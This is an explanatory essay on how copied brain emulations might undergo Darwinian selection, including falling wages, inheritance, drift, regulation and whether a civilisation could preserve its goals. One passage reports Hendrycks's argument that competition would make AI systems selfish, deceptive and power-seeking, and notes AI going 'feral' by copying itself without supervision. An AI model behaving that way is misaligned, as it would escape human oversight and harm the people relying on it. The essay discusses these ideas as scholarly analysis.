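# Evolutionary Selection Among Brain Emulations: Reproduction, Resources, Cooperation, Cheating and Mate Choice

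## Brain emulations, copying and lineages

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Older writing uses "upload" or "em" for the same thing. Nobody has made one or is close to doing so. Some economists and philosophers are interested in the idea anyway, mostly because software is easy to copy. If a person's mind ran as a program, there could be ten copies within hours, and some people would end up with far more copies than others. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that such copying would make human values evolve again in Darwin's sense, and quickly. That raises the question of which traits would spread, such as a desire for copies or money, or a readiness to help one's own copies or to cheat them. It also raises the questions of whether two emulations could combine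 into a new mind, and whether their tastes in partners might then become extreme, as biologists think some animals' tastes have.

### How to make one

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can imitate the low-level operations of an old games console so exactly that the console's games run on a laptop. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the term to brains. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal steps that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the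 actual memory, or report that there was none. This difference matters for evolution because a copy has to carry over dispositions that only show up in situations nobody has recorded.

Sandberg and Bostrom's route has three steps. Technicians first scan a preserved brain by slicing it very thinly and imaging every slice. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another) and estimates how strongly each one acts, to build a database of parts and connections. Finally, a computer simulates the brain by updating the state of each part from the states of the parts that feed into it. Hanson expects that an emulation without any connection to the world would go mad, so the simulated brain also needs some sort of body and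 surroundings.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of cells and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that researchers would need some understanding of the higher levels, to know which data to collect and to test the result. The plan also depends on an assumption they call scale separation, that below some level of detail, finer events stop mattering to behaviour and a model can leave them out. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that this level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

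People who can emulate a brain but don't understand it well enough to redesign it can change the population of emulations mainly by choosing whom to copy. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers have a limited set of useful tweaks and otherwise leave emulated minds unchanged.

Work on brain emulation has so far reached the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the largest complete wiring map to date, a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and they call modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain out of reach. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, and by Zanichelli and colleagues' count people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A working emulation also needs a model of how neurons behave, and the whole-brain fly models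 treat every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran such a model of 172,433 cells without fitting any parameter to the task. In a simulated body it reached 95% of the odour sources, against 18% after they shuffled the wiring, which is good evidence that the map carries real information. But hand-written rules controlled the steering and stepping, only seven of 15 known pathways met the tests set in advance, and about two thirds of the cells in the fly's smell-learning centre fired at any odour, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The fly model in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reproduced eight of 13 benchmark results fully, three partly and two not at all.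 In March 2026 the chief executive of a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that ready-made controllers in the virtual body produced the walking and grooming. Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists learning, hormones and internal state as largely missing. These would make one fly differ from another, so no emulation yet has a character that a copy could inherit.

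### What copying changes

Suppose the technique did work on people, and take Hanson's 1994 example of a contract lawyer. An employer who wants another lawyer like her today must wait for someone to grow up, go to law school and gain experience. A copy of the emulated lawyer could start the same day, because she would already have the original's training, memories and habits. The number of emulations could then grow as fast as factories made hardware to run them, provided somebody paid. Copying also spreads the cost of training, because once one lawyer has learned a new area of law, anyone can copy her without paying for that training again, much as a software firm writes a program once and sells it many times.

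The two lawyers are identical at the moment of copying and diverge from then on. Hanson supposes for simplicity that the original keeps her spouse, her job and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. A year later, they share a childhood and a career but not the last twelve months. Identical twins are a poor comparison because copies share everything up to the split, including opinions and grudges, and not just genes.

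A saved state, a stored snapshot of the mind at one moment, does not age. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store one at least every five minutes of their own experience. Snapshots protect against accidents, and they can also replace minds that have aged. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few centuries of subjective time, and a firm whose lawyer had become inflexible could run a snapshot from her prime instead. Descent can then work in ways that have no close match in animals. A version of the lawyer from decades ago can have new descendants, and a branch with no running members can return if somebody kept the file.

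Hanson estimates that the hardware cost of an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from perhaps a million times slower than human pace to a million times faster. An emulated lawyer running at a thousand times human speed would live through a year in just under nine hours, and each contract would cost about as much to draft as at human speed. Hanson also expects most work to be done by copies that are created at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close.

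### Lineages, fitness and drift

Suppose a lawyer is scanned in January and a hundred copies of her are at work by June. Those hundred are her copy clan, meaning the living copies descended from one scanned person. A lineage is one emulation together with all the copies descended from it, so it can begin at any point in the family tree. If the twelfth copy moves into shipping law and fills forty posts with copies of herself, she and those forty form a lineage within the clan. Two lineages in the same clan can compete for the same clients.

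The fitness of a lineage is the rate at which its copies, or the wealth that buys copies, grow relative to other lineages. Suppose that in one year the shipping lawyer's lineage grows from 100 to 300 while the number of all contract lawyers goes from 1,000 to 2,000. Her lineage has tripled, the population has doubled, and her share has risen from 10% to 15%. In general:

new share = old share × (growth factor of the lineage ÷ average growth factor)

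If everyone had tripled, her share would have stayed the same. Small differences in growth can change shares substantially if they last. A lineage that grows two percent a month faster than a rival doubles relative to that rival in about three years. The definition includes wealth because emulations pay to reproduce. Hanson argues that a lineage that copies itself just for pleasure would lead in numbers for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers.

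Selection is change in a population because some inherited traits lead to more copying than others. In evolutionary biology it requires variation, inheritance, and copying rates that depend on the trait. For example, the shipping lawyer might accept night work while the original refuses it, and copies of each would keep the habit. If employers order more copies of whoever works nights, most of the clan will work nights after a few rounds, although no single lawyer has changed her mind. Selection stops if any of the three conditions is missing. A clan whose members never diverged would have no variation to select among, and a law that allowed every emulation exactly one copy would leave the proportions unchanged. Whether all three conditions would hold among emulations is open to dispute, but inheritance looks stronger than in any animal. A copy starts with all its parent's values and even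 what the parent learned last week, whereas children take on their parents' values unreliably.

Drift is change in inherited traits that selection does not direct. A fire in a data centre might by chance destroy most of the lawyers who like early mornings, leaving fewer early risers in the clan. Or the original might grow cynical over thirty years of practice and pass the cynicism to every later copy, whether or not it helps them find work. Biologists mostly use the word for accidents like the fire, in which chance decides who leaves descendants. The wider sense suits emulations because they inherit the effects of experience. Copying in bulk should also make chance matter more, because a firm that makes ten thousand copies of one lawyer also copies whatever she happens to believe at the time. This is an inference from what biologists know of small founding populations, not a claim of Hanson's.

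### Why wages fall

The reason to expect copying on a large scale is that it pays. Hanson's lawyer is neutral about whether there should be more people like her. She agrees to a copy if the copy would find life worth living, which for simplicity means earning at least some minimum income. The copy could even begin in debt, with a loan for her hardware that she repays out of wages. Let *w* be the yearly wage, *c* the yearly cost of hardware, energy and bandwidth, and *x* whatever the lawyer insists on having beyond that. Copies are worth making as long as

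*w* > *c* + *x*

Every new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes *w* down. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100,000 dollars a year, an emulation costs 5,000 a year to run, and this lawyer wants another 5,000 for herself. The first copy leaves a surplus of 90,000 for lenders and owners to share. If ten times as many lawyers means a tenth of the pay, copying stops at that point, with the wage at 10,000. A rival who wants only 1,000 beyond her costs can then undercut her, and the wage falls towards 6,000. It cannot stay below 5,000, the subsistence wage, because a copy would then earn less than she costs to run.

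Lawyers who refuse to copy themselves would still see their pay fall. A few willing ones are enough to lower it, so long as there are too many of them to agree on keeping it high. Hanson concludes that many of the earlier lawyers would lose their places, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of one woman. He does not claim that pay must fall exactly to the floor. Copying would end sooner if no capable emulation thought a copy worth making at the going wage, although he expects such scruples to become rarer as the people without them multiply. *The Age of Em* gives a rough estimate that almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have a thousand useful tweaks. Total wealth would still rise, because far more work would get done.

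The fall could be gradual, because people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, early emulations would lack good bodies, and a clan with one set of habits may lack new ideas. Hanson raises all these points himself, and they affect the pace of the fall more than its direction.

### What the scenario assumes

The wage argument assumes that human-like labour will still be worth buying when emulations arrive. Hanson assumed in 1994 that designing an artificial mind from scratch would be harder than porting a natural one, and in 2016 he still expected artificial intelligence to be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations appeared. By the end of 2026 that order of events looks unlikely, because AI systems already do much skilled office work while brain emulation has only reached a simplified fly. A footnote to the 1994 article suggests that a slow artificial mind might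 manage contract law on the hardware of the day. If such a program drafts contracts for less than it costs to run the emulated lawyer, the price of the work falls below her subsistence wage and nobody lends money for another copy. Lineages could still grow at different rates, since emulations with savings could pay for copies themselves, but wages would no longer drive the process.

The scenario also needs copying to be legal, or at least hard to prevent. Hanson expects politicians to want restrictions as soon as emulations compete for jobs, and argues that a ban in one country would only delay the change until another country went ahead. In *The Age of Em*, he accepts that strong worldwide regulation could limit copying, but thinks the surveillance it would require would be hard to manage.

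## Whether copied minds would evolve, and whether this could be stopped

The three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance, and copying rates that depend on the trait) go back to a formulation by the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970. Anyone who argues that emulations would evolve also has to assume that there is enough time for the differences to add up and that nobody gets in the way. That makes four premises:

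1. Emulations differ from one another.
2. Copies inherit the traits that affect how often an emulation gets copied.
3. Differences in copying last long enough to change the population.
4. Nobody limits copying.

If all four premises are true, the population shifts towards whatever traits lead to more copying, whether or not anybody wants it to. The last is the most contested, because it depends on what people and emulations decide to do.

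### Where the differences would come from

Animals differ partly because cells make mistakes when they copy DNA. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote an error rate of about one letter in 100,000 before repair, and at most one in ten billion per generation after it. Copying software can be even more accurate. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests checking each copy against the original several times before running it. Random copying errors would then be too rare to produce enough variation for selection to act on.

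But the first people scanned would differ from one another as much as any group of people does. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would give up leisure to make more. Their copies would spread even if no emulation ever changed its mind. Hanson likewise expects the values of the few early emulations willing to work for the least to become dominant quite soon.

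Selection among a fixed set of scans would stop, though, once copies of the fastest-growing person had displaced everyone else, and it would resume only when new differences appeared. Hanson accepts this, and thinks the pace would then depend on how quickly values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He expects plenty of drift. Identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, he says, so he expects a member of a million-copy clan to try even harder to be different, including in her values. The observation about twins is weak evidence for that. It seems safer to say that copies with different jobs and friends would pick up different habits, as colleagues do now.

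Deliberate changes would add more variety. Bostrom points out that new mental abilities, or modules swapped between minds, could combine in ways nobody predicted. He doubts that anyone could prevent this without a static society that bans enhancement, personal experiment and social reorganisation, and he finds such a society undesirable in itself. He also mentions a milder measure, a safety pact in which an emulation who plans to change herself first gives agents she trusts the power to reverse the change if her earlier self would not have approved of it. An emulated lawyer, for example, might save a copy of herself, undergo enhancement, and a year later let the copy interview her and decide whether to restore the old version. Such a pact only binds people who want one, so the reckless would go on producing new variants. Since the original population would already include people who want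 to multiply, Bostrom concludes that preventing variation could only be a supporting measure.

### What a copy inherits

In a mailing list post, Hanson (2003) counts as a gene anything that physically codes for a creature's behaviour and passes to its descendants. By that definition, an emulation's memories are among her genes. He had argued in 1994 that because copies take on their parents' values so reliably, ideas picked up from other people would have less room to interfere with selection.

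Even reliable copying of a whole mind may not pass on a particular trait reliably, because what a parent learns between one copy and the next can remove it. Suppose that lawyers who accept night work get copied 10% more per round than those who refuse, but in each round some of the night workers tire of it and pass their distaste on to their copies. If one in eleven night workers gives up per round, the advantage disappears, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If one in twenty gives up, the habit spreads until 45% of lawyers have it. With one in a hundred, it levels off at 89%. These figures come from textbook population genetics rather than from Hanson. They suggest that inheritance has to be good, but not nearly perfect, for selection to have a large effect.

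A clan could avoid these losses by making every copy from the same stored snapshot. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes that copies could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values have diverged. A clan that did this would stop evolving internally, but its differences from other clans would be permanent, and selection between clans would be as effective as possible. Resetting copies would therefore preserve each clan's values but not the mix of values in the population. This is an inference, but it matters because resetting is also the main tool people suggest for preserving a civilisation's goals.

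Values also spread by imitation. Boudry and Friederich note that selection weakens when useful traits pass freely between lineages, as they do between firms that copy each other's products. A lawyer from a slow-growing clan might take up night work after seeing her colleagues do well from it, which spreads the habit without any lineage growing faster than the others. Hanson replies that people also inherit how open they are to other people's values, so if openness slows a lineage's growth, it will become rarer. That seems right over many rounds of copying, but work habits could change many times in the meantime.

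### How long a small advantage takes to matter

Suppose one lineage starts as one emulation in a million, and copies itself 10% more per round than everyone else. After *n* rounds, the ratio of this lineage to the rest is

1.1ⁿ ÷ 999,999

which reaches 1 when *n* = ln(999,999) ÷ ln(1.1), or about 145 rounds. For most of that time an observer would notice very little. The lineage needs 97 rounds to reach 1% of the population, then only 48 more to reach half, and another 48 to reach 99%. Starting out rare is less of a handicap than it sounds: a lineage that began at one in a thousand would still need 72 rounds to reach half.

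The calendar time this takes depends on the length of a round. If clients choose each morning which of Hanson's one-day workers to order, a round lasts a day. In ordinary human reproduction, a round lasts about 25 years.

| Extra copying per round | Rounds from one in a million to half | If a round is a day | If a round is 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | 3.8 years | 35,000 years |
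| 10% | 145 | 5 months | 3,600 years |
| 50% | 34 | 5 weeks | 850 years |
| 100% | 20 | 3 weeks | 500 years |

The right-hand column helps explain why selection on human values seems unimportant now. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, and hardly anyone does. Human desires fit circumstances that no longer exist. They might catch up if conditions stayed the same for long enough. Hutterite women, for example, whose religious community opposes birth control, have averaged about nine children each. But technology and customs change within decades, long before such a difference in family size could change what most people want. Hanson argues that fast copying would let selection catch up with a changing world again.

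This only follows if emulations speed up copying by more than they speed up changes in business conditions, and they would speed up both. In Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, an economy of such minds might double every few months. Suppose the one-in-a-million lineage owes its 10% advantage to a quirk of contract law that lasts 50 rounds. It grows about 117-fold, to roughly one in 8,500, and then stops gaining. With daily copying, 50 rounds take seven weeks, and many business conditions would last longer than that. With monthly copying, they take four years, during which Hanson's economy might have doubled a dozen times. Traits that help in almost any market, such as working hard for little pay, are much more likely to stay useful for 145 rounds than a talent for one branch of law.

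Another objection is that lineages with different values might copy themselves at the same rate. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses a version of this by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people and somebody who wants to fill it with copies of himself both need resources first. If both see this, they will save, expand and defend themselves in the same way, and neither will outgrow the other. Selection depends on what lineages do, so it can't favour one goal over another when both lead to the same behaviour. Tomasik finds this plausible for far-sighted planners, but expects that much of today's kindness would disappear, since it comes from feelings rather than plans. Emulations would begin as ordinary people, who often spend money on present concerns, so at first their values would affect their growth rates. The objection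 would get stronger as the less strategic lineages dropped out.

### Selection, drift and breeding

Selection, drift and deliberate design can produce the same change, but they call for different remedies. Suppose emulated contract lawyers become more punctual over a decade. Restoring old snapshots would undo the change if it came from drift or from an engineer who edited punctuality into every lawyer. It would not be enough if the cause was selection, because clients would go on ordering the more punctual lawyers.

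Hanson thinks cultural drift is the larger problem for people today. He writes in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that the norms and status markers of the world's cultures now change faster from within, face weaker selection and vary less from place to place than they did a few centuries ago. He sees falling fertility as one result. For digital minds, by which he means both emulations and human-level AI, he expects selection to be much stronger. If regulation let wages fall to subsistence, poverty, disease and war could destroy badly adapted groups as they did centuries ago. He sees no reason for the natural rate of drift among digital minds to differ much from ours. Cheap communication would push them towards a single world culture, but groups might handle the transition in different ways and grow apart.

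The prediction of stronger selection depends on wages falling, and so on human-like labour still being worth buying. Emulations with comfortable savings would rarely go bankrupt. Selection among them could still be faster than among people, because copying is quick, but it would be less harsh than Hanson describes. He also thinks human control could prevent strong selection, because digital minds whom people effectively enslaved could not form their own cultures. The whole civilisation's culture would then keep drifting until they revolted. Hanson's *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is a little more hopeful, since people who object to capitalism running more of human life seem to mind less if it runs the world of AIs. Market competition might then be strong enough to end the drift, but it would favour cultures that persist and multiply, which need not be good ones.

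Nobody can say which traits would spread without knowing what determines who gets copied. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, mainly on this point. In 2023 Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, and that competition between companies and states would therefore make them selfish, deceptive and keen on power. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet the conditions but reject his conclusion. They argue that selfishness tends to evolve when no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet most breeds are meek, because people put down aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding.

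Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. They consider house cats only half domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI developers control which systems get released, and Boudry and Friederich think that customers, regulators and courts would push those choices towards safety even in a ruthless market. They give the example of airlines, which compete hard while flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They don't think domestication guarantees safety, since people can breed dogs to fight. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that go feral, meaning that they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision.

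It is unclear how well the comparison with breeding applies to emulations, which Boudry and Friederich do not discuss. An AI system may never acquire a drive for self-preservation, but an emulation of a person would start with one. In a shorter account of the same argument, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) concedes that thousands of years of domestication have not removed this instinct from cattle, which still kick and struggle at slaughter. A breeder of emulations would have to remove selfishness, which is harder than never introducing it. The comparison also depends on who decides to make the copies. Hanson's lawyer decides for herself and takes out a loan for her copy's hardware, so by Boudry and Friederich's test she is feral. A company that owned her snapshot and ordered copies as needed would be a breeder. Hanson's investors are somewhere in between, because they lend to the few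 capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson thinks this would make values evolve faster than blind selection could. The comparison with breeding is therefore a good reason to doubt that emulations must become more selfish, but not a reason to expect that they would stop evolving.

Boudry and Friederich go further and suggest that very intelligent agents would plan their own evolution, so that blind selection would fade. Hanson answered a similar suggestion in 2003 by pointing out that animals already steer their own evolution in a sense, by choosing mates, and that selection shapes how they choose. Selection would shape breeders' choices too. A breeder who selects emulations for kindness, and whose population grows slowly as a result, will lose ground to one who selects for growth. Foresight alone does not prevent this. Something would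 also have to stop the breeders from competing, or make it safe for them to lose.

### Who could limit copying

Bostrom worries that emulations who keep their consciousness and their taste for human pleasures, whom he calls "eudaemonic agents", might lose out to others who drop these traits to save effort. He does not forecast this, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to dismiss the possibility. He doubts that anyone could keep such rivals from arising, so he proposes changing which traits give an advantage. An outright ban on the rivals would be crude and would sacrifice a lot of useful work. He prefers to tax them and subsidise the eudaemonic agents, at rates that let the eudaemonic agents go on thriving. In the earlier example of a lineage with a 10% advantage, a tax that cut the advantage to 1% would delay parity from 145 rounds to about 1,390, and a tax that removed it would prevent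 parity.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that people who value a good life could pay for it themselves, without a tax. More productive rivals might rob them or lobby for unfair laws. Their values might change over long periods, with no guarantee that as many other people would come to share their original values. There is also a free-rider problem, since a million people may all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future while each knows that one donation makes no noticeable difference.

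Bostrom then argues that no single country could steer this evolution. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that two countries start with emulation economies of equal size. One taxes its most productive emulations, and its economy doubles every four months. The other has no such tax, and its economy doubles every three months. After a year the second economy is twice as large as the first, and after five years it is 32 times as large. Selection has then moved from emulations to countries. Bostrom adds that a government might foresee this and drop the tax before its economy fell behind.

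Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top that can enforce basic rules. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. A superorganism, meaning a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, might also grow into one. He does not recommend building a singleton straight away, because it could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime.

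In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) doubts that any kind of government would stop its citizens from evolving. If a strong democratic world government decides who may reproduce, he argues, descendants will be selected for gaining influence over that government. Under an autocrat, they will be selected for pleasing the autocrat. This suggests that under Bostrom's subsidy, the emulations who multiply would be those best at persuading the tax office that they have rich inner lives. Some of them really would have such lives, and the subsidy would work to that extent. The only way Hanson sees to prevent evolution is to make all the relevant change extremely slow. He thinks this would need a strong government for the whole civilisation and would risk gradual decay, and he does not consider it worthwhile.

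Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could stop this evolution is probably too strong. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists a world government as one of three things that could prevent an "evolutionary future", meaning one that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed.

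Another way to stop this evolution is strong coordination without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot a day. They enforced these rules themselves. States similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Emulations might reach such agreements more easily if they could prove their intentions by letting others inspect their minds. Assadi thinks it is too early to count on this, because technology may help deceivers as much as inspectors. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking code for checking nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The winning program would accept objects as warheads even if they contained very little fissile material.

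The remaining possibility is that defence becomes much easier than attack. Groups could then live as they liked and survive, even if they couldn't outgrow or conquer anyone. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life for as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. Similarly, a slow-growing clan of emulations could keep its computers and energy supply whatever its neighbours did. Selection would continue, because the clan's share of the total population would still shrink. Bostrom would count even that as a great loss, because the faster growers would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

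Assadi turns the list into a lower bound on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi declines to put numbers in the formula, but probabilities of 60%, 60% and 50% would give a bound of 18%. To get it below 1%, someone would need to be about 80% confident of each safeguard, even assuming the others had failed. The bound assumes that competition produces a result almost nobody wants whenever all three safeguards are missing, and people who are happy with what competition brings will not accept that. It also leaves out the possibility that a world government exists but does nothing about the problem. The formula is useful mostly because anyone who dismisses the problem has to say which safeguard they are counting on.

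All of these arrangements except the defensive one need some way to catch cheats. An authority that enforced a worldwide limit on copying would have to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough to recognize a disguised illegal emulation. Computer security today gives little reason to think this is possible. But perfect enforcement may not be necessary. Laws against drunk driving keep it at a tolerable level even though police do not catch every offender. An authority could tolerate illegal lineages until they made up, say, 1% of the population, and then act. A lineage with a 10% advantage takes 48 rounds to grow from 1% to half of the population, which is almost a year if a round is a week. A lineage that doubles relative to the rest each round takes seven rounds.

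The size of the advantage therefore matters. Small edits to existing emulations would probably bring small gains, and regulators running at a fast speed would have plenty of time to respond. But emulations competing with biological humans could multiply so much faster than them that waiting for 1% would be reckless. Cheap hardware would make regulation harder in both cases, because a regulator can keep track of a few large data centres more easily than millions of machines in people's homes.

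### Whether a civilisation could keep its goals

A world government that taxed fast-copying lineages would also have to stay committed to the tax. Its officials' values could drift, and in a few centuries they might see no point in it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make this problem solvable. Writing preserves values badly because later readers have to guess how an old text applies to a new case, but a stored mind could answer questions about the new case. With digital error correction and copies in many places, such minds could survive for millions of years without losing information.

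They accept that a mind might change its values as it learns, but think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. When an important or unfamiliar decision came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of an original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start several copies, brief each differently, and have them discuss the case. Large numbers of minds with slightly different backgrounds could settle routine questions by majority vote, so that random changes in a few of them would cancel out. This argument is about what is feasible, not what anyone is likely to do, and the case that the institution could last millions of years assumes that it starts with military and economic dominance.

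Majority voting does not correct mistakes that all the voters share, and copies of one person would share many. If the original lawyer tended to fall for a certain kind of bad argument, every fresh copy of her would too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a cautious institution could refuse to consider arguments that might change its values and, in the extreme case, halt progress in philosophy. They hope that few institutions would go that far.

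Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is more doubtful. He grants that copyable minds would help, and that goals that drift for long enough may reach a stable state and stay there. But he expects that a future society, like present ones, would have no single set of goals written down. Its actions would emerge from many agents pushing in different directions, and nobody would know which part to freeze. Software is also easier to edit than brains, so without strenuous efforts to prevent it, values might change faster than they do now. Minds under competitive pressure to improve themselves quickly might not check that each improvement left their goals intact.

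Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman disagree with Tomasik less than they seem to, because they start with an institution that already dominates the world and he starts with many separate actors. Tomasik leans towards thinking that lasting goal preservation is hard, and expects that if it ever happens, values will have changed a great deal by then, perhaps so much that they would look almost completely alien to people today. Among emulations, selection could change values quickly during that delay. With daily copying, a lineage with a 10% advantage goes from one in a million to half the population in five months, so a government that took ten years to set up a system for preserving values might end up preserving the ones that selection had already produced.

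## Desire to reproduce, and attitudes to work and deletion

If selection did change emulations' values within months, the change would start with the people who agree to be copied. Hanson's example assumes a contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like her around, but he accepts that real emulations would care. They might like the company of their copies and dislike the extra competition for work. The lowest wage at which a person agrees to another copy reflects all of these feelings.

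### Who agrees to be copied

People might agree to have copies that earn low wages for several reasons. Some enjoy being alive even when life is hard, some love the work, and some might want as many copies as possible. Others might agree because they don't regard a copy as themselves and don't care what happens to it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, thought such egoists would be easy to find even today. Hanson argued in the same discussion that a low-wage economy needs only people willing to have low-wage copies, not anyone so unusual. If a large fraction of people are willing, employers lose very little by requiring it.

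Employers lose little talent by choosing only from willing candidates, unless willingness is rare. Suppose an employer wants to copy the best lawyer among 1,000 candidates, and legal talent follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If half the candidates are willing, the employer picks from 500 and still gets someone at about 3.0. If only one in a hundred is willing, the employer picks from ten and gets someone at about 1.5, and might prefer a brilliant lawyer who asks for more.

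Suppose three lawyers do equally good work. Ann would agree to be copied if the copy earned at least 60 a day, Ben if it earned at least 30, and Cleo if it earned at least 12. Running a copy costs 10 a day. If contract lawyers earn 200 at the start, all three agree, and lenders make money on every copy. Pay falls as the copies join the market. Below 60, Ann agrees to no more copies, and her existing ones start to think their lives aren't worth the trouble. Ben stops agreeing below 30. Cleo continues until the wage reaches 12, when copies of this one lawyer hold nearly all the jobs and each has 2 a day to spend on herself.

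An emulation who works as a lawyer need not have started out as one. Hanson points out that if pay in a trade covers the cost of learning it, willing emulations from other trades will borrow money and retrain. If scanning is expensive, or if early emulations run fast and gain a lot of experience before rivals appear, he thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. Talent would then earn little extra pay. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the economics site Econlib, Hanson argues that the most skilled emulations would be as plentiful as any others, so firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

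In a footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson says that the lowest wage wins per unit of product, not per hour. This changes the example if Ann drafts six contracts a day while Cleo drafts one. Ann's 60 a day comes to 10 per contract, against Cleo's 12, so Ann takes the market while keeping 50 a day for herself. If Ann is that productive only because she takes long walks and reads novels in the evening, the walks and novels spread with her. Such selection removes comforts that cost more than they add to output, which Hanson calls "frills", but it can leave workers fairly comfortable. How comfortable depends on what makes people productive.

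### Why the keenest copiers fall behind

This example uses invented growth rates to show how long a lineage that copies itself for pleasure could keep an early lead. Suppose two lineages start with 100 members each. The first copies itself for pleasure and borrows heavily to do so, even for copies who can't find good work. It grows 10% a round for five rounds, then only 2% a round because of its debts. The second makes a copy only when the copy will earn more than it costs, and grows 5% a round throughout.

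| Round | Copies for pleasure | Copies that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 128 |
| 13 | 189 | 189 |
| 20 | 217 | 265 |
| 100 | 1,057 | 13,150 |

The lineage that is eager to copy itself leads until about round 13, but by round 100 the other lineage outnumbers it twelve to one. Because copies cost money, Hanson expects the largest lineage after many rounds to be the one whose members earn the highest return on their spending, whether on copies, training or rest. Emulations who are too reluctant to copy themselves also lose out, because they pass up profitable copies.

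This shows that an impulsive desire for descendants is a handicap, but not that a strong one is. Like Christiano's far-sighted planners, a woman who wants as many copies as possible in a thousand rounds' time would behave just as the careful lineage does. The discussion of saving covers how far ahead people look.

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's Econlib posts, raised a more basic doubt. In Malthus's account of population, sexual desire produces children whether or not anybody wants more workers. Emulations don't make copies as a side effect of something pleasurable, so Woolsey asked why there would be so many. In the 1994 argument, the answer is that lenders and employers want the copies, and the emulation only has to agree. An emulation's number of descendants would then depend on its willingness to sign a contract, and human evolution did almost nothing to prepare people for that choice.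 This is a reason to expect willingness to vary widely between people at the start, and so to respond quickly to selection.

A fondness for children would be a hindrance, and Hanson thinks it may be the hardest value to change. Early technology probably couldn't build a baby's brain from scratch, or scan a child's brain and make it develop properly. Even later, he expects children to be a bad investment. At 10 a day, the hardware for one child costs 73,000 over twenty years, excluding teachers' pay, whereas a copy of an adult lawyer earns from the first day. If the child then earns Cleo's wage of 12, the 2 left over each day would take 100 years to repay the 73,000 without interest. Running the child faster doesn't help, since hardware costs rise roughly in line with speed.

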